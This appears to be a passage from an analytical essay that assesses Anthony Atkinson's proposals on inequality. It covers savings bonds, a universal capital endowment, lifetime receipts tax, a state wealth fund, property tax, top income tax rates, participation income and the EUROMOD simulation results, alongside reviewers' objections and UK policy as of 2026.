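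This gap increases inequality by slowing the growth of small savings and by providing the income of the financial services industry, where pay is very unequal. Under Proposal 5, the government would sell savings bonds that pay a guaranteed rate above inflation, with a limit on each person's holdings. Atkinson thought that competition from the state would work better than regulation, such as a cap on pension fees.

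If inflation is 2.5 per cent a year, £10,000 of savings earning 0.5 per cent interest will be worth about £8,200 in today's money after ten years. In a bond that pays 1 per cent above inflation, the same savings will be worth about £11,000 in today's money. If the bonds pay more than the government's normal cost of borrowing, taxpayers cover the difference. Banks would lose deposits or have to offer better rates.

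Shareholders earn more than savers partly because they can lose their money, so not all of the gap is profit for the financial industry. A guaranteed bond removes that risk, so small savers should not expect it to pay the full return on capital. The limit on holdings would stop the rich from collecting most of the subsidy, but people with no savings would get nothing, so the proposal would mainly help households in the middle. In The New York Review of Books, Piketty calls it particularly sound, and it is probably among the least controversial of the fifteen.

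### An inheritance for everyone

Proposal 6 would give everyone, including people with no savings, a sum of money on becoming an adult. They could use it to pay for education, start a business or help buy a home. Atkinson objected to some people inheriting a great deal and others nothing, but he did not regard inheritance as bad in itself.

An early version of the idea appears in Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797), which proposed a national fund that would pay everyone £15 at the age of 21, as partial compensation for land that had become private property. In 2005 Britain introduced child trust funds, tax-free savings accounts to which the government contributed, but the coalition government that took office in 2010 abandoned them. Atkinson had suggested in 1972 that the state should pay a capital sum with the pension. He later decided it should go to the young instead, because they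 could no longer count on being richer than their parents. He told Parramore that the payment would move money from his own generation to younger ones.

According to Piketty in The New York Review of Books, Atkinson estimated that existing inheritance tax revenue would pay for slightly more than £5,000 per young adult, and a reformed tax for about £10,000. Roughly 750,000 people in Britain turned 18 each year, so £5,000 each comes to £3.75 billion and £10,000 each to £7.5 billion. The government was already spending the existing revenue on other things, so it would have to replace that money.

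The reform therefore has to double the revenue. Atkinson proposed a top rate of 65 per cent, compared with 40 per cent now. But even if that rate applied to every taxable pound, revenue would rise by only five eighths, enough for a little over £8,000 each. The rest would have to come from gifts and bequests that now escape the tax.

Inheritance tax applies to what a person leaves, and generally ignores gifts made more than seven years before death. Proposal 10 is designed to reach those gifts through a lifetime capital receipts tax, which is charged on the total a person receives in gifts and bequests over their lifetime, apart from a small annual allowance.

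Under the basic rules of inheritance tax, with 40 per cent due above £325,000, the bill on an estate of £1 million is £270,000 however many people share it. If each heir instead paid 40 per cent on lifetime receipts above £150,000, a single heir would pay £340,000, five equal heirs would pay £100,000 between them, and seven would pay nothing. Parents would have a reason to include grandchildren, or anyone else who has received little. Atkinson thought this could reduce inequality between generations and between men and women, and he cited John Stuart Mill, who had argued that the state should encourage people to spread wealth.

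The example also reveals a conflict with Proposal 6, because the more widely people spread their wealth, the less the tax raises for the endowment. The centre-left think tank IPPR calculated in *Death and Taxes* (2010) that a tax on gifts above £150,000 could raise £1 billion more than inheritance tax. Added to the £3.75 billion, this would pay for an endowment of only about £6,300. IPPR was more sceptical in an earlier report, *Fair Dues*. It expected the tax to cost more to collect and comply with, and found that one version would probably raise slightly less than inheritance tax and might be less progressive. On this evidence, taxing recipients would not fund a £10,000 endowment without high rates and few exemptions.

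Inheritance tax is still a tax on estates in 2026, with the same £325,000 threshold and 40 per cent rate. Since April 2026 large farms and family businesses have received less relief, and most unused pensions will become taxable in April 2027. Frozen thresholds and higher house prices had already raised annual revenue to about £8 billion, or around £10,000 for each person turning 18 (about £7,000 in 2015 prices).

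Yee calls the £10,000 proposal timid and argues that a rich family can gain more over 18 years from the tax relief on a child's savings account. At a return of 4 per cent, £10,000 produces £400 a year, which would barely change the Gini coefficient for income. The lump sum would matter much more to a young person who needs a deposit or course fees and whose parents cannot help.

Piketty generally preferred guaranteed access to basic goods such as education, health and culture to a cash payment, although he liked the direct link between inheritance tax and "inheritance for all". His reservation is reasonable, since £7.5 billion a year would also pay for a lot of teaching, and an 18-year-old may spend a cash sum badly.

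Piketty later went much further than Atkinson. In *Capital and Ideology*, published in French in 2019, he proposes to give every 25-year-old €120,000, then about £101,000, and to pay for it with taxes on wealth and inheritance of up to 90 per cent. *Piketty's latest bright idea*, a hostile comment from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a newspaper that described the policies as extreme. O'Neill, in *Justice, Power and Participatory Socialism*, places Piketty in an egalitarian tradition associated with Meade and Atkinson. Piketty evidently changed his mind about giving people cash, though he need not have given up his earlier preference, because a country can provide both an endowment and good public services. But in Britain a payment of £101,000 would cost at least £80 billion a year, about ten times what inheritance tax raises.

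### A fund owned by the state

Atkinson complained that politicians worry about the national debt and ignore what the state owns. In 1979 the British state's assets exceeded its debts by about three quarters of national income. That surplus shrank after the privatisations of the 1980s and was close to zero by 1997. Under Proposal 7, an Investment Authority would rebuild the surplus by buying shares and property for a sovereign wealth fund. It would buy only minority stakes in companies, so this would not be nationalisation, and the income would help pay for public spending. Meade had suggested something similar, and as early as 1964 he asked who would own the capital if automation reduced the demand for labour. A state fund that owned shares in the companies that automate would give the public part of their profits.

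Suppose that the state's net worth returned to three quarters of national income and earned 4 per cent a year, which is 3 per cent of national income. If this income would otherwise have gone to private owners, with a Gini coefficient of 80 as in the earlier example, and the government instead paid it out equally to everyone, the overall Gini would fall by 0.03 × 80, or 2.4 points. That is a large effect for one policy. But Atkinson accepted that the state can build up net worth only by running budget surpluses, which means higher taxes. A state that started from zero, ran a surplus of 1 per cent of national income every year and reinvested all returns would need more than forty years to reach three quarters of national income, assuming growth of 1.5 per cent. Present taxpayers would pay, and most of the benefit would go to people who are now children or not yet born.

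*Book Review* calls the link between the fund and inequality tenuous and points out that a state with few assets can still levy taxes. This is partly right, since a corporation tax of 25 per cent already gives the government a quarter of companies' taxable profits without its having to buy any shares. But a fund can own foreign companies, whose profits Britain mostly cannot tax. This could matter a good deal if other countries own most of the robots. Yee argues that the state could always find infrastructure projects with better returns than shares or property. If so, it should build those first, but better railways would not protect the public if labour's share of income fell.

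The RSA's reviewer would also like employees to acquire more shares in their firm the longer they work there, or to own part of it jointly through a trust. This would give workers some control over the firm, which a minority stake held by the state does not. But it would not help people without jobs, and workers whose firm failed would lose their wages and savings at the same time.

In 2024 the British government set up a National Wealth Fund with capital of £27.8 billion, about 1 per cent of national income. It is closer to a public investment bank, because it lends and invests mainly to attract private money into clean energy and industry. Atkinson wanted a fund that would build up the state's own wealth.

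### Taxing homes in proportion to their value

Council tax, the annual local tax on homes, takes a much larger percentage of the value of a cheap home than of an expensive one. According to Atkinson's figures, which Piketty gives in The New York Review of Books, the tax was around £1,000 a year on a home worth about £100,000, or 1 per cent, and £2,000 to £2,500 on a home worth £1 million, or 0.2 to 0.25 per cent. This is mainly because the tax depends on broad bands of value, and the tax in the highest band is only three times that in the lowest, however expensive the home. In England, the bands still use values from 1991.

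Council tax is a legacy of the poll tax, a flat charge per person that Margaret Thatcher's government introduced in 1989–90 in place of a tax based on property values. The poll tax led to riots and helped end her career, and council tax replaced it in 1993. Piketty considers council tax almost as regressive, and finds it odd that stamp duty, which people pay when they buy a home, is steeply progressive while the annual tax is regressive.

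Proposal 11 would replace council tax with a proportional or progressive tax on a home's current value. The average rate of council tax in 2014–15 was 0.54 per cent of a home's value. If everyone had paid that rate, the bill on a £100,000 home would have fallen from about £1,000 to £540, and the bill on a £1 million home would have risen to £5,400. Tenants pay council tax too, so many would gain, although landlords might take back part of the saving by raising rents. Owners of expensive homes would pay more tax, which would also reduce what buyers are willing to pay for those homes. Atkinson thought low council tax had helped to push up house prices, so he would have welcomed a fall.

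Some people in expensive homes, such as a widow who bought in London forty years ago, have low incomes. Yee notes that owners could perhaps pay by giving the state a stake in the home. If the widow's home is worth £1 million and she defers the extra £3,000 or so a year, the state would own about 6 per cent of it after twenty years, ignoring interest and changes in price. Councils in poor areas pose a harder problem because they have few expensive homes. If the rate were the same everywhere, they would collect less than they do now, so central government would have to make up the difference.

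In 2026 council tax still works in much the same way. In the November 2025 Budget, the government announced an annual surcharge, from April 2028, on homes in England worth at least £2 million. It will range from £2,500 to £7,500, at most 0.15 per cent of the home's value.

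## Income tax and benefits: the proposals, their simulated effects and the objections

The remaining proposals concern income tax, benefits and foreign aid. Atkinson would raise tax on middle and high incomes and spend most of the money on families with children and on adults who have low incomes or cannot work.

### The new tax rates

In the 2014–15 tax year, Britain had income tax rates of 20, 40 and 45 per cent. Under Proposal 8, the rate would start at 25 per cent and rise in steps to 45 per cent on income above £55,000, 55 per cent above £100,000 and 65 per cent above £200,000. The government would also remove exemptions and reliefs to make more income taxable.

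On its own, a starting rate of 25 per cent would hurt the low-paid. The Earned Income Discount in Proposal 9 prevents this by letting people deduct up to a fifth of their earnings or pension from their taxable income. Atkinson, Leventi and colleagues (2017) give the details in *Reducing poverty and inequality through tax-benefit reform and the minimum wage*. Under the 2014–15 rules, a worker on £20,000 paid 20 per cent of everything above a £10,000 allowance, or £2,000. In one version of the reform, she has an allowance of £8,000 and a discount of £4,000, and pays 25 per cent of the remaining £8,000, also £2,000. The discount shrinks once earnings pass £23,333 and disappears at £35,000. Someone earning £60,000 would pay about £2,800 more income tax, and someone earning £300,000 about £34,000 more.

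### The dispute over the top rate

A top rate of 65 per cent is high by recent standards but not by those of the 1970s. According to Tax Policy Associates' *Tax cuts and tax rises* (2024), the 83 per cent rate of 1979 applied to earned income above £24,000, or about £120,000 in today's money. Atkinson's top rate would start at more than twice that level. The Thatcher government cut the top rate to 40 per cent by 1988. Labour later raised it to 50, and the Conservative Chancellor George Osborne reduced it to 45 from 2013.

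Osborne's decision drew on the Mirrlees Review, a study of the British tax system led by the economist James Mirrlees for the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS). The review estimated that a top rate of 40 per cent would raise the most revenue. If that is right, a rate of 65 per cent would raise less than the rate it replaced.

Atkinson (2013), in the German article *Optimale Besteuerung und Spitzensteuersatz*, explains the calculation, which needs two numbers. The elasticity of taxable income, e, is the percentage by which top earners' taxable income falls when the share they keep of an extra pound falls by 1 per cent. It may fall because they work less or find ways to avoid tax. The Pareto coefficient, a, measures how concentrated top incomes are. The average income of everyone above a high threshold is a/(a − 1) times the threshold, so a lower coefficient means more income at the very top.

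Suppose that the top rate, t, applies above a threshold h, and that the people above it have an average income of m. A small increase in the rate brings in (m − h) times the increase from each of them, but loses e × m × t/(1 − t) times the increase because they report less income. Revenue is highest when the gain and the loss are equal. Since h/m is 1 − 1/a, this happens at

t = 1/(1 + ae)

The Mirrlees Review used 0.46 for e and 1.67 for a, which gives a rate of 56.6 per cent for all taxes together. Because of employer's National Insurance at 13.8 per cent, it cost an employer £113.80 to pay a top earner an extra £100. After income tax at 40 per cent and employee's National Insurance at 2 per cent, she kept £58, which bought goods worth about £48 before VAT at 20 per cent. Total tax was therefore already above 57 per cent of what the employer paid, and lowering it to 56.6 per cent would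 mean cutting the income tax rate to about 39 per cent.

Kanbur reports four replies that Atkinson makes in the book. The simplest is that the elasticity is very uncertain. In the 2013 article, Atkinson gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.71, which puts the best income tax rate between 24 and 62 per cent. The tax authority's own estimate was 0.48, but Browne (2012) points out that, under its model, there was a one-third chance that the best rate was below 30 or above 75 per cent. Browne and Phillips (2017), in *Updating and critiquing HMRC's analysis of the UK's 50% top marginal rate*, still found significant uncertainty in both directions. This uncertainty is as good an argument for a lower rate as for a higher one, and even 62 per cent is less than Atkinson proposed.

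His second reply is that the review assumed top earners paid as much as possible in other taxes, which left the least room for income tax. The best rate is 46 per cent for self-employed people, who do not pay employer's National Insurance. If they also save half of any extra income or spend it on goods without VAT, the rate rises to 51 per cent.

Third, Atkinson argues that some of the extra income top earners gain after a tax cut comes at other people's expense. When tax rates are high, a chief executive has little reason to fight for a bigger bonus and may concentrate on expanding the firm instead. Atkinson cites Piketty and others, who account for such bargaining and find a best total rate of 83 per cent, which would allow an income tax rate of about 75 per cent. But he concedes in the article that if top earners create jobs for others, the best rate is lower than the formula implies.

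The fourth reply is that taxes should be fair as well as raise revenue. In the article, Atkinson used the example of Universal Credit, then a new benefit, which claimants would lose at a rate of 65p for each extra pound of pay. He suggested that top earners should keep no more of an extra pound than claimants do, which would justify a top rate above 50 per cent even after allowing for other taxes. The withdrawal rate has since fallen to 55 per cent, so the same principle now supports a lower top rate.

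Atkinson is right that 40 per cent is not a firm limit, but uncertainty and the treatment of other taxes do not justify a rate as high as 65 per cent. To justify that rate, he needs either strong bargaining effects or a public that values fairness more than revenue. Removing tax reliefs would strengthen his case because, as the IFS notes, the elasticity is smaller when people have fewer ways to shelter income from the tax.

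### Benefits for children and adults

About four fifths of social security spending on people below pension age was means-tested by 2014, compared with a quarter in the late 1970s. Atkinson objected to means-testing because claimants face high marginal tax rates when they lose benefit as they earn more, and because some people who are entitled to help never claim it, either because the forms are complicated or because they feel ashamed.

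Proposal 12 would therefore pay a much larger Child Benefit to every family. In the 2017 study, it rises from £20.50 to £89.15 a week for the first child and from £13.55 to £52.50 for each other child. The £52.50 is the amount an additional child adds to a family's poverty line. Taxing the benefit would recover only some of it from richer families, because in a couple it counts as the income of the parent who has less. A banker whose wife has no income would pay no tax on the benefit for two children. In slides for a lecture in Vienna, Atkinson presented Child Benefit as part of a basic income for children throughout the European Union.

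For adults, Atkinson offered two alternatives. Proposal 14 would renew social insurance by raising benefits and extending them to more people. The study simulates raising the basic state pension by a quarter and contributory unemployment benefit by 56 per cent. The proposal builds on a system that people already know, but it does little for those with insecure jobs and gaps in their contributions.

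Proposal 13 would pay a participation income to every adult who works, studies, cares for someone, volunteers or is too ill to do so. In the study it is £75 a week, or £3,902 a year. People whose pension or unemployment benefit is already higher get nothing extra, and those on means-tested benefits lose part of those benefits. The tax-free allowance is abolished, and every tax rate except the top one is five percentage points higher than in the social insurance version. The allowance was worth £2,000 a year to most taxpayers, so about half of their participation income only replaces it.

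A review published by BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, argues that the participation condition is pointless. Earlier research suggested that it would exclude only about 1 per cent of people, so it would be easier and cheaper to pay everyone. This is convincing on administrative grounds. The condition might still be worth its cost if it persuades voters that nobody is getting something for nothing, but officials would have to check how millions of people spend their time.

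### What the packages would do

Atkinson had used microsimulation to study tax reforms since the 1980s. Piketty recalls that when the Chancellor announced a cut in the top rate to 40 per cent in 1988, Atkinson was in the opposition's room in the House of Commons with his colleague Holly Sutherland, and worked out the effects before the speech ended.

For the 2017 study, Atkinson, Sutherland and three colleagues applied EUROMOD, a computer model of European tax and benefit systems, to data from a survey of 25,200 British households. They calculated each household's income under the 2014–15 rules and then under two reform packages. Both packages included the new income tax and the larger Child Benefit. One also raised social insurance benefits, and the other added a participation income. Each package paid for itself, assuming nobody changed their behaviour.

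| | 2014–15 rules | Social insurance | Participation income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 31.9 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| People in poverty | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| Children in poverty | 16.1% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Households gaining 5% or more | – | 34% | 43% |
| Households losing 5% or more | – | 10% | 21% |
| Average marginal tax rate, after lost benefits | 36% | 41% | 48% |

The social insurance package would only just achieve the three-point fall in inequality that Atkinson considered substantial. The participation income package would achieve nearly twice that, reversing more than half of the ten-point rise in British inequality between 1978 and 1990. It would reduce inequality more for the same money because it reaches poor households that get no insurance benefits or do not claim means-tested ones.

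In one of the study's examples, a couple with two children both work 40 hours a week at the minimum wage, and each earns £13,125 a year. Under the social insurance package, their Child Benefit rises by about £5,600, but they lose £3,200 in means-tested benefits and pay £1,800 more tax, so they end up about £540 better off. Under the other package, they also receive two participation incomes and gain about £3,300 after higher taxes.

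| Family's income after tax and benefits | 2014–15 rules | Social insurance | Participation income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents work | £27,638 | £28,182 | £30,923 |
| One works, one is unemployed | £23,634 | £24,576 | £23,568 |
| Difference | £4,004 | £3,606 | £7,355 |

The last row shows what the family gains from the second job. Social insurance protects the family better if one parent becomes unemployed, but it makes that parent's job less worthwhile. With a participation income the second job is worth almost twice as much, because the payment continues whether or not the parent works. The pattern is the same across the whole sample, where people in work lose on average 51 per cent of their pay to tax and lost benefits under the old rules, 63 per cent under the social insurance package and 45 per cent under the participation income package.

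Atkinson criticised means-testing for its high marginal tax rates, but both packages raise the average marginal rate for people who already have a job. With a participation income, the reduction in means-testing lowers that rate by about 4 percentage points, but higher income tax adds 14. Three quarters of workers in the poorer half of households would keep less of each extra pound they earned than before. However, 2.2 million of the 9 million households on means-tested benefits would no longer need them, and the rest could come off them at a lower level of earnings than under the existing system.

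Pensioners would be the main losers from a participation income. Their state pension would usually cancel it out, and they would pay tax on all their other income. Of households with someone aged 65 or over, 39 per cent would lose at least 5 per cent of their income, compared with 2 per cent under the social insurance package.

The assumption that nobody changes their behaviour matters most at the top. The Mirrlees figures imply that people with incomes above £200,000 receive about £500,000 on average. Someone with that income pays £135,000 on the part above £200,000 at a rate of 45 per cent, and would pay £195,000 at 65 per cent if her income stayed the same, as the simulation assumes. But she would keep 33p of each extra pound instead of 53p, and with an elasticity of 0.46 her taxable income would fall by about a fifth. The government would then collect roughly £130,000, less than it does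 at 45 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.21 it would collect about £164,000. In either case, the packages would probably raise less than the study assumes, and the government would have to pay smaller benefits or find the money elsewhere.

Atkinson and colleagues also simulated an increase in the minimum wage from £6.31 an hour to a living wage of £7.85, or £9.15 in London. More than a quarter of workers would get a rise, but the Gini would fall by only 0.2 points and the poverty rate by 0.4 points. The effects are small because many low-paid workers live in middle-income households, and many of the others would lose benefits as their pay rose. A living wage may be worth having for other reasons, but on this evidence changes to tax and benefits would do far more to reduce inequality between households.

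The package in the book differed slightly, with a smaller Child Benefit and a larger participation income. Atkinson designed it to leave a surplus of £2.5 billion a year for the capital endowment, guaranteed jobs and foreign aid. In slides for his London School of Economics lecture, he put the fall in both the Gini and the poverty rate at 4 points.

### Growth, globalisation and cost

Atkinson used those figures to answer the objection that the country cannot afford his programme, arguing that the taxes would cover the benefits. This is a good reply as far as the arithmetic goes, but it depends on how top earners respond. The surplus is also small compared with what it was meant to fund. Proposal 15 would raise the aid target from 0.7 to 1 per cent of national income, which would have cost about £5 billion a year in 2014, twice the surplus.

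Besides making his point about monopoly power, Atkinson answered the objection that redistribution reduces growth by arguing that standard economic models ignore safeguards in the design of benefits. Unemployment insurance, for example, normally goes only to people who have worked and are looking for a job, so it discourages work less than an unconditional payment would. Standpoint's review, *For Richer, For Poorer*, doubts the new tax rates but finds Atkinson particularly strong on this subject, because China has grown fast with great inequality and Poland has grown without it. Such comparisons show that growth does not require great inequality, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen in Britain if the average worker's marginal tax rate rose by 5 or 12 points.

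Atkinson answered the objection about globalisation by arguing that countries are not just passive victims of world markets. Prospect's reviewer considers his focus on national policy misplaced, because companies, capital and highly paid people can now move abroad. This mobility is a serious problem for the top tax rate. The estimate of 0.46 comes from the tax cuts of the 1980s, when moving was harder, and the true figure may now be higher. Mobility is much less of a problem for Child Benefit or pensions, and many of the people who would pay for them are on middle incomes and unlikely to emigrate.

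In his review, Piketty calls the effect of the book "exhilarating" and says that its tax and benefit proposals would bring British inequality and poverty down from near-American levels to roughly the European average. His only criticism is that the plan focuses too much on Britain. Atkinson lists a minimum tax on multinational companies merely as an idea to pursue, although Britain plays a central part in tax competition and tax havens. But Piketty also considers this national focus the book's main strength, because a government that can act alone has no excuse for waiting. Both judgements are reasonable. Britain could have introduced most of the fifteen proposals on its own in 2015, but it has since adopted a 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinationals as part of an agreement among more than 130 countries.

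### Voters

Prospect's reviewer predicts enormous political resistance to Atkinson's proposals, because voters have repeatedly rejected the high taxes of the 1970s and many think that people on benefits do not deserve help. The reviewer would accept top rates of 60 to 70 per cent on incomes above about £300,000, mainly to discourage excessive pay, but objects to higher taxes on headteachers and others with good but ordinary salaries, who would provide much of the revenue.

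In the simulations, 54 per cent of households gain and 28 per cent lose with social insurance, compared with 58 and 36 per cent with a participation income. These majorities may not be enough to get either proposal passed, since people usually mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. The participation income reduces inequality more, but it is harder to pass because pensioners are especially likely to vote. A government would probably do better to start with social insurance.

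Aid is even harder to defend to voters. Prospect's reviewer calls the 1 per cent target an anachronism and argues that poor countries need a route into the world economy more than they need money. Standpoint's reviewer, who has worked in international aid, warns that spending targets can be very wasteful. Both objections are good reasons to judge aid by its results instead of its share of national income, though neither shows that more aid could not be well spent.

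In 2026 the top rate of income tax is still 45 per cent and now applies to income above £125,140. Child Benefit is about £27 a week for the first child, and families lose some or all of it once one parent earns more than £60,000. The government is cutting overseas aid from 0.5 per cent of national income to 0.3 per cent by 2027.
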